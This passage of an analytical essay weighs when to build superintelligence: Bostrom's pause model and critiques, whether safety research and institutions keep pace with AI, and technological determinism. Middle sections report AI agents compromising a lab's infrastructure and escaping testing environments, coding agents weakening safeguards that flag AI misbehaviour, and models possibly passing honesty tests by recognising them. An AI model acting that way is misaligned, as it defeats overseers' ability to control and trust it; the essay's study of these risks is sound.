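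He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of Phase 2, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for the next year. It then falls at 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and at 2 per cent a year after that. On this schedule, the first 16 months of the pause cut the risk almost in half. At the 5 per cent rate, the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left.

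A short pause therefore captures most of the benefit. Suppose AGI is five years away, a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk, and research reduces that risk by 5 per cent a year until AGI arrives. The best pause is then about nine months. But if people could also choose how long Phase 1 lasts, the best choice in the model would be to skip the five years altogether and then pause for 16 months. This is the idea behind Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

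His schedule implies a launch risk of about 10 per cent on the fast route and 9 per cent on the slower one, which takes four and a half years longer. For people who mainly want to live longer, the fast route is attractive. On the impersonal view, the extra percentage point of risk outweighs any benefit from arriving a few years early, so the fast route is worse unless the background risk of extinction is above roughly a quarter of a per cent a year.

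The motto also relies on the model's assumption that researchers get the same burst of progress however quickly they reach AGI. If they need years of earlier work to know what to test, rushing through Phase 1 would waste part of the burst. Someone must also be able to stop at the end, which is harder when competitors are close behind.

Testing could help people decide how long to pause. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 10 per cent risk passes nine tests out of ten on average, and one with a 20 per cent risk passes eight. The tests therefore mostly identify very dangerous systems, but they still help. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the average pause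 from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Bostrom concludes that people should choose a rule for responding to evidence instead of a launch date.

### Pauses that go wrong

The calculations treat timing as something people can control. Bostrom warns that real attempts to pause could backfire in many ways. People might pause too early, decide it was pointless, and refuse to pause later when it would help more. Work might move to less careful developers, or into military programmes if governments exempt national security. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly and dangerously when the pause ends. A temporary halt might become permanent, and the measures needed to enforce it could push the world towards totalitarianism.

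He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. Under a tightly enforced international ban, no competitor could catch up, so the pause could not end that way.

One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that many of the dangers Bostrom lists involve a failed pause, such as one that people evade or lift too soon, and so don't count against a successful one. This is a fair point, but people can only choose to attempt a pause, so anyone who proposes one has to consider how likely it is to fail and what would happen then. Bostrom doesn't estimate the probabilities of these dangers, so his list can't show that pausing is a bad bet. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

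### Is this the right way to count?

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Much of the criticism in the discussion of the paper concerned its moral standpoint. Jan Kulveit argued that even people alive today care about more than years of good life, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had.

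Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality, and that it's useful to work out what each part implies. About children, he said that people also love their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch, so concern for children and concern for parents might roughly cancel out. He also thought governments act more as if they care about current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live.

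The last claim is probably true, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion, because caring even a little about future generations makes the best delay much longer. One commenter reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the case that starts at 20 per cent risk and improves by 10 per cent a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Average life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, still about 25 times the baseline of 40. The longer delay would cut the risk of extinction at launch from nearly 19 per cent to about 6. Every case the commenter tested gained a delay of at least four years.

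Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch kills, so the simple model gives the same score to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97 per cent of people. A commenter pointed out that the second outcome is horrifying, yet better for anyone who cares about humanity's survival, since the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom answered that the simple model ignores how benefits and harms are distributed, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead.

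The best launch date also varies from person to person. On the basic formula, with safety improving by 10 per cent a year, someone with 10 years left should accept a launch risk of about 48 per cent, and someone with 60 years left only 13 per cent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. This assumes they would share in the benefits, which several commenters doubted. One asked whether the calculation would still look attractive if only billionaires got to live for 1,400 years. Others worried that the people controlling a superintelligence might use it to dominate everyone else. The model leaves out that outcome, because in it a launch either succeeds for everyone or kills everyone.

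### Could people put it off forever?

In the basic model, people who decide to wait three years before launching won't decide on another three-year wait a year later. The formula gives a level of risk to accept, and the recommended wait shrinks as safety research brings the risk down to that level. A commenter also suspected that the launch would be postponed forever, because a year later the living would still have 40 years left on average.

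Bostrom describes more realistic ways for people to keep postponing. Decision-makers could say "not today" each time the launch date arrives, like someone who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water. The people in charge might also always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, with each new group finding its own reasons for delay. He thinks competition would probably prevent repeated postponement, but he worries more about it if a single developer is dominant or an international body has wide discretion over timing.

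### Living longer without superintelligence

As Bostrom accepts, people would have much less reason to rush if medicine could greatly extend life on its own. If they became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, they could expect fewer deaths from waiting 50 years for a safer launch than from waiting 10 years now. In one scenario with a starting risk of 80 per cent, cutting the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds lengthens the best pause from 6 to 18 years. Halving the discount rate as well lengthens it to 34 years.

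Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper never estimates how likely advances against ageing are, even though they could change its conclusion. Some also asked about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would make a later launch better for existing people. But he said that progress against ageing has been slow, and that few people sign up for cryonics even though he sees a decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough to be revived. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the search for treatments, which he took as a reason for any pause to come late.

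He gave no probabilities in reply, so the objection still holds. For anyone who expects good anti-ageing treatments within a few decades, the recommended delays are too short.

### When the prize is economic growth

The economist Charles Jones has modeled a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, how long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

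A simplified calculation shows why. Let g be the growth rate while the AI runs, δ the yearly extinction risk, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v

Suppose v starts at 6, growth is 10 per cent a year and the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year, so the planner should stop when v reaches 10. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and less use for extra money, and γ determines how fast it rises. If γ is 1, v takes 40 years to reach 10, and the planner accepts a 33 per cent chance of extinction over that time. If γ is 2, v takes about four and a half years, and the planner accepts a chance of about 4 per cent.

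Jones found that the planner will tolerate far more risk if AI reduces ordinary deaths as well as raising incomes. People soon run out of valuable things to do with extra income, but extra years of healthy life may keep most of their value. Bostrom's results therefore depend mainly on the assumption about medicine, and someone who expects AI to bring mostly wealth should be much more cautious.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* models gradual adoption across many parts of the economy instead of a single launch. Society learns over time how dangerous the technology is, and some industries may be unable to stop using it after a disaster. The best policy is usually to adopt slowly at first, then faster as people learn more. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technological growth is a reason to adopt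 it more slowly. This approach suits technologies that people can try out in a few places first. It is less useful for a system whose first serious failure could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

### What changes the best delay

| Assumption | Effect on the best delay | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Future generations count | Much longer | Extinction costs far more than lost time |
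| Other dangers or ordinary death rates are higher | Shorter | Fewer people survive the wait |
| The launch starts out riskier | Longer, if research can reduce the risk | Waiting prevents more expected deaths |
| Safety research is very fast | Shorter | Researchers finish most of the work soon |
| Safety research achieves almost nothing | Usually shorter | Waiting buys little |
| Safety research is much easier on the finished system | Shorter beforehand, with a pause afterwards | The pause buys more safety than earlier delay |
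| Tests can reveal how dangerous the system is | Shorter or longer | The date depends on the results |
| Medicine extends life without superintelligence | Longer | Waiting costs fewer lives |
| Later years of life count for less | Longer, unless the launch makes life much better | Most of the added years are far away |
| Extra years or extra income lose value quickly | Longer | Success brings a smaller prize |
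| The worst off get extra weight | Usually shorter | Many of them can't wait |

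## Do safety research and institutions speed up when AI does?

The simplest calculations about waiting assume that safety research lowers the risk at a steady rate, whatever the pace of AI. The case for speed assumes that protection accelerates along with technology. It fails in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, where protection follows a schedule that doesn't depend on the pace of technology. Which assumption is more accurate depends on the kind of protective work. AI can help an engineer write a test for dangerous behaviour in an afternoon, but work that depends on the result of an election still has to wait for it.

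### Work that waits for the calendar

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna had designed its vaccine two days later. American regulators authorised it in December. A computer that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months, because most of that time went on manufacturing and on trials, in which researchers had to wait to see which volunteers fell ill. Some of the waiting was a choice, because deliberately infecting volunteers might have given an answer sooner, but nobody ran such a trial in 2020.

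Suppose, with invented numbers, that a protective measure takes four years, with three spent waiting for votes, trials or court rulings and one spent on desk work. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, the measure still takes 3.1 years. Suppose also that a new AI model takes two years to develop, and AI can speed up all but two months of that. With the same tenfold speedup, the model would be ready in a little over four months.

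The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force more than three years later, in August 2024. ChatGPT came out about halfway through that period, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft hadn't covered. Most of the Act's rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

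Legislators can move much faster when they are frightened. The United States Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, with little time for debate. So passing a law, unlike running a vaccine trial, has no minimum duration, though a slow legislature spends some of its time finding mistakes.

Lawsuits can begin even sooner. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had compromised its research infrastructure. By mid-November California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The state is seeking a court order requiring safeguards, which may take a long time to obtain.

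In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the scientific and technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade. People would have landed on the Moon in 1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come about eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. But officials would still have needed to sleep, and American voters would have chosen a president only twice in the decade, compared with 25 times over the real century.

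MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring about something like this by doing far more research than people can. They also expect it to help with the resulting decisions. But they argue that people can't leave every hard question to wiser AI systems, because some will come up before those systems exist.

The thought experiment assumes that a century of technology would all fit into a decade. Many of the century's inventions needed factories, clinical trials and years of testing, which are also hard to rush. If software advanced much faster while medicine and manufacturing moved at twice their usual speed, the decade would be disorienting, but governments would have more time to deal with the physical changes.

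### Too early to know, too late to change

Lawyers call the gap between invention and regulation the pacing problem, a term used in the title of a 2011 book by Gary Marchant and colleagues. Passing laws faster would close only part of the gap, since legislators also have to know what to regulate. David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He cited a British royal commission from the early days of the motor car, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

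The dilemma gets worse when a technology spreads faster. Suppose its harms become clear after four years of use, and it becomes entrenched after twelve. Legislators then have eight years to act, which is enough time for a law that takes three years to pass. If the technology spreads and its harms appear four times as fast, legislators have only two years, and the same law passes a year too late. Some harms, such as effects on how children develop, take a fixed time to appear. If these still took four years, the technology would have been entrenched for a year before anybody noticed them.

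Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes are easy to correct. A government that can withdraw an AI system from its benefits offices within a week can take its time learning about that system. The advice is much less useful for irreversible mistakes, which matter most for existential risk.

### Does safety need more thinking in sequence?

Technical research may still take a minimum amount of time, even though it doesn't have to wait for voters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued this in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). FAI stands for friendly AI, meaning AI that is reliably good for people. Yudkowsky expected it to require a chain of mathematical insights, each depending on the one before. Unfriendly AI seemed to him easier to build from many separate pieces and likely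 to benefit more from computing power. Extra people and money would therefore help unfriendly AI more, so slower economic growth would improve the chance of friendly AI.

A simple formula captures the idea. Let D be the years of thinking that have to happen in order, W the person-years of work that people can share out, and n the number of researchers. Then

time to finish = D + W/n

Suppose safe AI needs 20 years of serial thinking and 100 person-years of shareable work, while unsafe AI needs 5 and 1,000.

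| Researchers on each project | Safe AI | Unsafe AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 years | 55 years |
| 40 | 22.5 years | 30 years |
| 60 | 21.7 years | 21.7 years |
| 100 | 21 years | 15 years |

More researchers help both projects, but with equal numbers above 60, the unsafe one finishes first. This is why Yudkowsky wasn't reassured by the argument that growth would also pay for more safety research.

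A reply that June, *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, argued that growth has the opposite effect. If people become more productive while the population stays the same, each researcher does more work in a lifetime. One person can then do in sequence what several would have divided between them, which helps research that is hard to divide. In the formula, doubling everyone's speed of work halves both D and W/n, so both projects finish in half the time and in the same order as before.

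It therefore matters whether AI gives a laboratory more researchers or faster ones. So far it looks more like the former, with many agents working in parallel as assistants while people still choose the direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, and that more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents at once.

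That could change quickly. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgment. When they looked at ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models, they credited those ideas to people. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The evidence for Yudkowsky's premise is thin. Somebody asked for a fuller statement of it in 2020, in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, and the answers cited the 2013 post and an interview in which Christiano appears to reject the claim. Yudkowsky also had in mind AI derived from a theory of stable self-improvement, whereas engineers train today's leading systems. Much of today's safety research consists of experiments that many people can run at once. A complete solution might still need a long series of insights, but nobody has shown how long that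 series would be.

Yudkowsky never proposed a campaign against growth. He thought one would achieve little and might backfire. Commenters said that the cause of a slowdown could matter more than the slowdown itself. A cold war between the United States and China would hold back both economies while speeding up military AI research. One commenter thought that high growth with total peace would be much better than low growth with conflict.

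### Learning from the systems themselves

The strongest reply to Yudkowsky is that researchers learn most about safety when they have an advanced system to study, which is also why Bostrom's two-phase model puts the pause at the end. If so, years of extra thinking beforehand may be less useful than a few months of studying such a system.

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave some staff access that year to a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests that theorising had not produced, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action.

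But the researchers learned from failures, which is acceptable only while the failures are survivable, and they needed time to act on what they learned. After finding in July that agents had compromised its infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and brought it back with heavy restrictions. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. A company can evidently respond within days, far faster than any legislature. But if new models arrive faster, each set of lessons is useful for less time before the next system fails in some other way.

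The restrictions also slowed research overall less than they slowed work on the restricted model. In August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59 per cent in the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

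OpenAI hopes that AI will also do safety research, since a system that can improve models could look for ways to control them. It adds that more capable systems can be harder to monitor, and that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". (Alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.) Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, at about the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

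### What AI has sped up so far

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often the company's agents finish researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over, not only from better models.

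The averages combine very different success rates. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some of that monitoring may be safety work, but a training run can go wrong in many ways unrelated to danger. The figures don't include a success rate for making a model more honest or harder to misuse.

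Between January and September, contributions in OpenAI's "Safety & Alignment" category grew by 77 per cent, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. EconoTimes reported that the company attributed the rise to new hires, staff changing teams and the aftermath of the July incident. This is encouraging because it shows that a laboratory developing AI quickly can still move people into safety. But the figure measures effort rather than results, and the increase partly followed an accident. OpenAI also reported in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, so having agents do more of the work can itself create a safety problem.

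The best outside evidence on capability is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of the company's employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

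METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop capabilities from accelerating further over the next year. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, less than a year away. Such an extrapolation is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

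An AI system can improve a benchmark score by trying thousands of changes and keeping those that work. It could improve the score on a good numerical test of honesty in the same way. But a model might pass such a test because it has learned to recognise tests, and checking whether this has happened is a much less well-defined task. If AI speeds up the measurable parts of research most, capability research may advance faster than safety research even when a laboratory gives both the same tools.

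Outside reviews also take time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this judgment on November 5, nearly four months later, even though it had much better access than most regulators.

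Checking and experiments are also bottlenecks outside AI companies. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 British and American scientists. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and many also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The study concludes that the bottleneck has moved towards physical experiments and validation.

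A backlog can grow even while science speeds up. A laboratory that used to think of 10 hypotheses a year and test 8 added 2 to its backlog each year. If it now thinks of 30 and tests 16, it adds 14, although it is testing twice as many. The scientists were also estimating their own savings, and the survey covered science in general, not safety research specifically. Still, the survey suggests that AI will speed up the design of defences such as vaccines more than the laboratory work needed to develop them. The same bottleneck should slow down someone trying to make a pathogen, who also has to get experiments to work, so we can't tell from this evidence alone whether attackers or defenders gain more.

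*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyses more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT research plan. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise. Of those who answered a survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had signed up to use it.

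A surge of AI results can require a lot of checking, even in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reported. Mathematicians agree on what a sign error is, but a claim that an AI system is safe to release is harder to check. It usually comes without a proof, and an error might not show up until people are using the system.

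### If organisations set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see less reason to fear that AI will outrun society as a whole. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital with a better diagnostic model, for example, still has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

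If they are right, institutions have more time than one would expect from a graph of benchmark scores. In Collingridge's terms, a technology that spreads slowly takes longer to become entrenched, and early users still discover its problems in the meantime. Kapoor and his co-authors also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits the uneven success rates at OpenAI. This gap would make AI slower to take over many jobs, but also slower to help with alignment or legislation, which are both very open-ended.

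Organisations are slow to change, which protects people from harms that depend on wide adoption, such as mass unemployment. It gives much less protection from a small group that uses AI to build a weapon, or from a system that escapes its developer's control, because neither threat requires wide adoption. AI companies also reorganise unusually fast. OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers before June 2026, but about three times as many by mid-August.

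Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Spare hospital capacity, backup systems and rehearsed recovery plans help against attacks that nobody predicted, which avoids part of the Collingridge dilemma. Putting these in place takes years, so a government that waits for proof of danger will probably start too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want preparation to begin now, and anyone who expects protection to lag behind AI could support that without taking a view on how fast AI should advance.

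## Can anyone change the direction of technology, or only its timing?

If nobody can change where technology leads, people can only choose how soon they get there. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job, hold roughly this view. *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way, rather than to a ship's captain who picks a destination. They argue that AI that replaces workers entirely is coming, so the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for somebody else to build it.

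This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and largely determines what society becomes. It combines three claims:

1. People will eventually invent every important technology that is possible.
2. They will do so in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses.
3. Roughly the same kind of society will result.

If all three claims are true, dp/ds is zero, because going faster makes the same future arrive sooner without changing its odds. Beff's appeal to the "will of the universe" treats the claims as one in much the same way. But the first claim could be true even if the other two are false.

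### Will people invent everything?

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) stated a careful version of the first claim, which he called the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could give them. A capability is something people can do, such as crossing an ocean in a day, whichever machine they use. Bostrom argues that neglecting a line of research only postpones the result, because either somebody finds another route or general advances make the neglected route so easy that it takes very little effort.

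The conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continues, as would happen under a lasting worldwide ban. The conjecture also has no deadline, so an invention that arrives a thousand years late still fits it.

Bostrom didn't infer the other two claims from the first. He wrote that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and customs around them, people's choices and chance. He also noted that people who obtain a capability might never use it.

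### How often do people invent the same thing?

The best evidence for determinism is how often different people invent the same thing at about the same time. On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the method still used to smelt aluminium. Ogburn and Thomas (1922) collected 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once people had railways and electric motors (quoted in Kelly, 2010).

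Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* points out that a list of simultaneous discoveries can't show how common they are. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) reports Clancy's tentative estimates that 2 to 3 per cent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and that a given invention has perhaps an 8 per cent chance of being reinvented in the next decade. If that rate held steady, a second inventor would take about 120 years to appear on average.

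That probably far overestimates how long the world would have waited if the first inventor had failed, because people seldom try to reinvent something they can buy or read about, and patents give them another reason not to. So the low rates don't refute the first claim, but they mean we can't use famous near-ties like the telephone to judge how quickly a typical invention would have come anyway.

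In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Funders, governments and researchers influence where that attention goes. If they all ignore a problem for 50 years, Merton's second condition isn't met, even if every tool needed to solve it already exists.

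### Is the order fixed?

Barnett and colleagues are right that inventions have prerequisites. Nobody could build a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. But prerequisites fix the order only within a single line of research. If two independent lines each have three steps that must happen in sequence, people could complete the six steps in 20 different orders, such as finishing one line before starting the other or alternating between them. With ten steps in each line, there are 184,756 possible orders.

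Luke Drago makes the same objection in *Technocalvinism*, without the arithmetic. He argues that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person, so both sides of this argument have a product to promote. His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved.

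Kelly acknowledges in *Progression of the Inevitable* that to prove the order of inventions is fixed, one would have to rerun history and see the same inventions appear in roughly the same sequence. Isolated societies are the closest thing to a rerun. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, money, street grids, bureaucracies and the concept of zero. Drago replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, even though the Maya built a paved road more than 60 miles long. He rejects the usual explanation, a lack of suitable draught animals, because people can push carts.

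Both sets of examples are selective, but together they fit the first claim better than the second. Societies with similar problems often reach similar solutions, but they can also leave a useful solution unused for centuries.

Barnett and colleagues weaken the second claim when they discuss regulation. They accept that people can delay some technologies, and can do so more easily when a good substitute exists. But anyone who can delay one technology without delaying another can change which comes first. If a dangerous tool would arrive in 2030 and its antidote in 2035, delaying the tool by six years reverses the order, even though both inventions remain inevitable.

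Barnett and colleagues fall back on a narrower claim, that people can't forgo technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because a determinist can always say that any technology people gave up wasn't advantageous enough. His warning is fair, but the claim can be tested if someone specifies the advantage beforehand. Barnett and colleagues do this for AI, predicting that countries that reject it will quickly fall far behind.

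### Research follows prices

Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the idea that incentives affect what people invent, not just how much. John Hicks proposed an early version in 1932, arguing that when labour becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists also distinguish pace from direction in the phrase "the rate and direction of inventive activity", the title of a well-known 1962 conference volume. The debate about AI needs a similar distinction.

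A company choosing between two research projects will roughly compare

chance of success × profit per sale × expected sales

for each. A tax can reduce the profit, a government can raise expected sales by promising to buy the product, and earlier research can improve the chance of success. Economists have found evidence of such effects in medicine, textiles and energy.

One of the best studies, *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016), tracked the car patents of 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. It counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and patents for internal combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, it included only those patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan.

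Fuel prices change for many reasons that might also affect research, so comparing years of high and low prices would prove little. Aghion and colleagues instead compared carmakers, which sell in different countries and so face different fuel prices. They estimated each company's exposure to each country from where it had sought patents between 1965 and 1985, before the study period began, and gave larger economies more weight. A company with two thirds of its early patents in the United States and one third in Germany would respond more to American fuel prices than to German ones. The researchers could then test whether companies facing a bigger rise in fuel prices changed their research more than other companies did in the same year.

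A 10 per cent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. The estimate for clean patents is quite uncertain. Its standard error implies a range of roughly 2 to 18 per cent, and in one check the effect was not significant under two alternative statistical methods. Public research subsidies, another way of trying to redirect research, had no significant effect in the main results.

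Aghion and colleagues also found path dependence, meaning that earlier choices affected later ones. A company with 10 per cent more past clean research later produced about 3 per cent more clean patents. A company also produced about 1.7 per cent fewer clean patents when other companies in the countries where its inventors worked had done 10 per cent more dirty research.

When Aghion and colleagues simulated fuel prices staying at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean car research didn't overtake the dirty stock until well after 2030. A permanent 40 per cent price rise brought the date forward to 2020. The same rise had much less effect when they removed the influence of past research from the simulation. Path dependence makes it hard to change an industry's direction, but it also helps keep the industry on its new course.

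Customers' values can also influence the direction of technology, as prices do. In *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues studied 8,562 firms in the car industry between 1998 and 2012. Firms with more environmentally minded customers were more likely to produce clean inventions, especially where competition was strong. Competition gave these firms a reason to act on their customers' values, because customers could go elsewhere, whereas determinists usually expect competition to override people's values.

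This is good evidence against the second claim, at least over a few decades, but much weaker evidence that anyone could stop an important technology. That is because engineers had already invented both electric and petrol cars, each can do much of the other's job, and dirty research continued despite the higher price. For AI, the results suggest that taxes, liability rules and government purchasing could change which kinds of system companies work on first.

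### Why small early differences can last

A simple model shows how much the timing of a push can matter. Suppose two rival technologies have produced one breakthrough each, and each one's chance of producing the next equals its share of all breakthroughs so far. If the first technology produces the next breakthrough, its expected share of all later ones rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If each already had 100 breakthroughs, one more would raise it to only 50.2 per cent.

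In this model, neither technology is inherently better. A much better technology may win despite a bad start, and Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to do so. They argue that someone with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

Drago thinks AI that assists people could keep up with automation if companies invest in it early. He compares it to solar power, which couldn't compete with fossil fuels until subsidies kept the industry going long enough for costs to fall. As manufacturers gained customers, they produced more panels and learned to make them more cheaply. He expects assistive AI to have many more individual customers than automation, and therefore to improve faster.

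The solar example shows that public money can support a technology while it is still expensive. But solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, while an AI assistant needs a person's time and full automation does not. Drago also relied partly on the weakness of AI agents in 2025, and they have improved greatly since. His argument is more convincing for work where people value human involvement, such as judging a trial, than for work where customers only want the result.

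### When people held back

Human cloning is the hardest example for determinists to explain. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and many countries then banned the cloning of babies. Nobody is known to have produced a cloned child. The procedure would put children at serious risk, most people find it repugnant, and hardly anyone needs it. Barnett and colleagues call it an apparently genuine counterexample, but they say that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any real advantage, and that one generation of restraint is too short to tell us much. The slow payoff does make cloning different from AI, which can earn money within weeks of its release. But the case still shows that people don't always develop a technology just because it is feasible.

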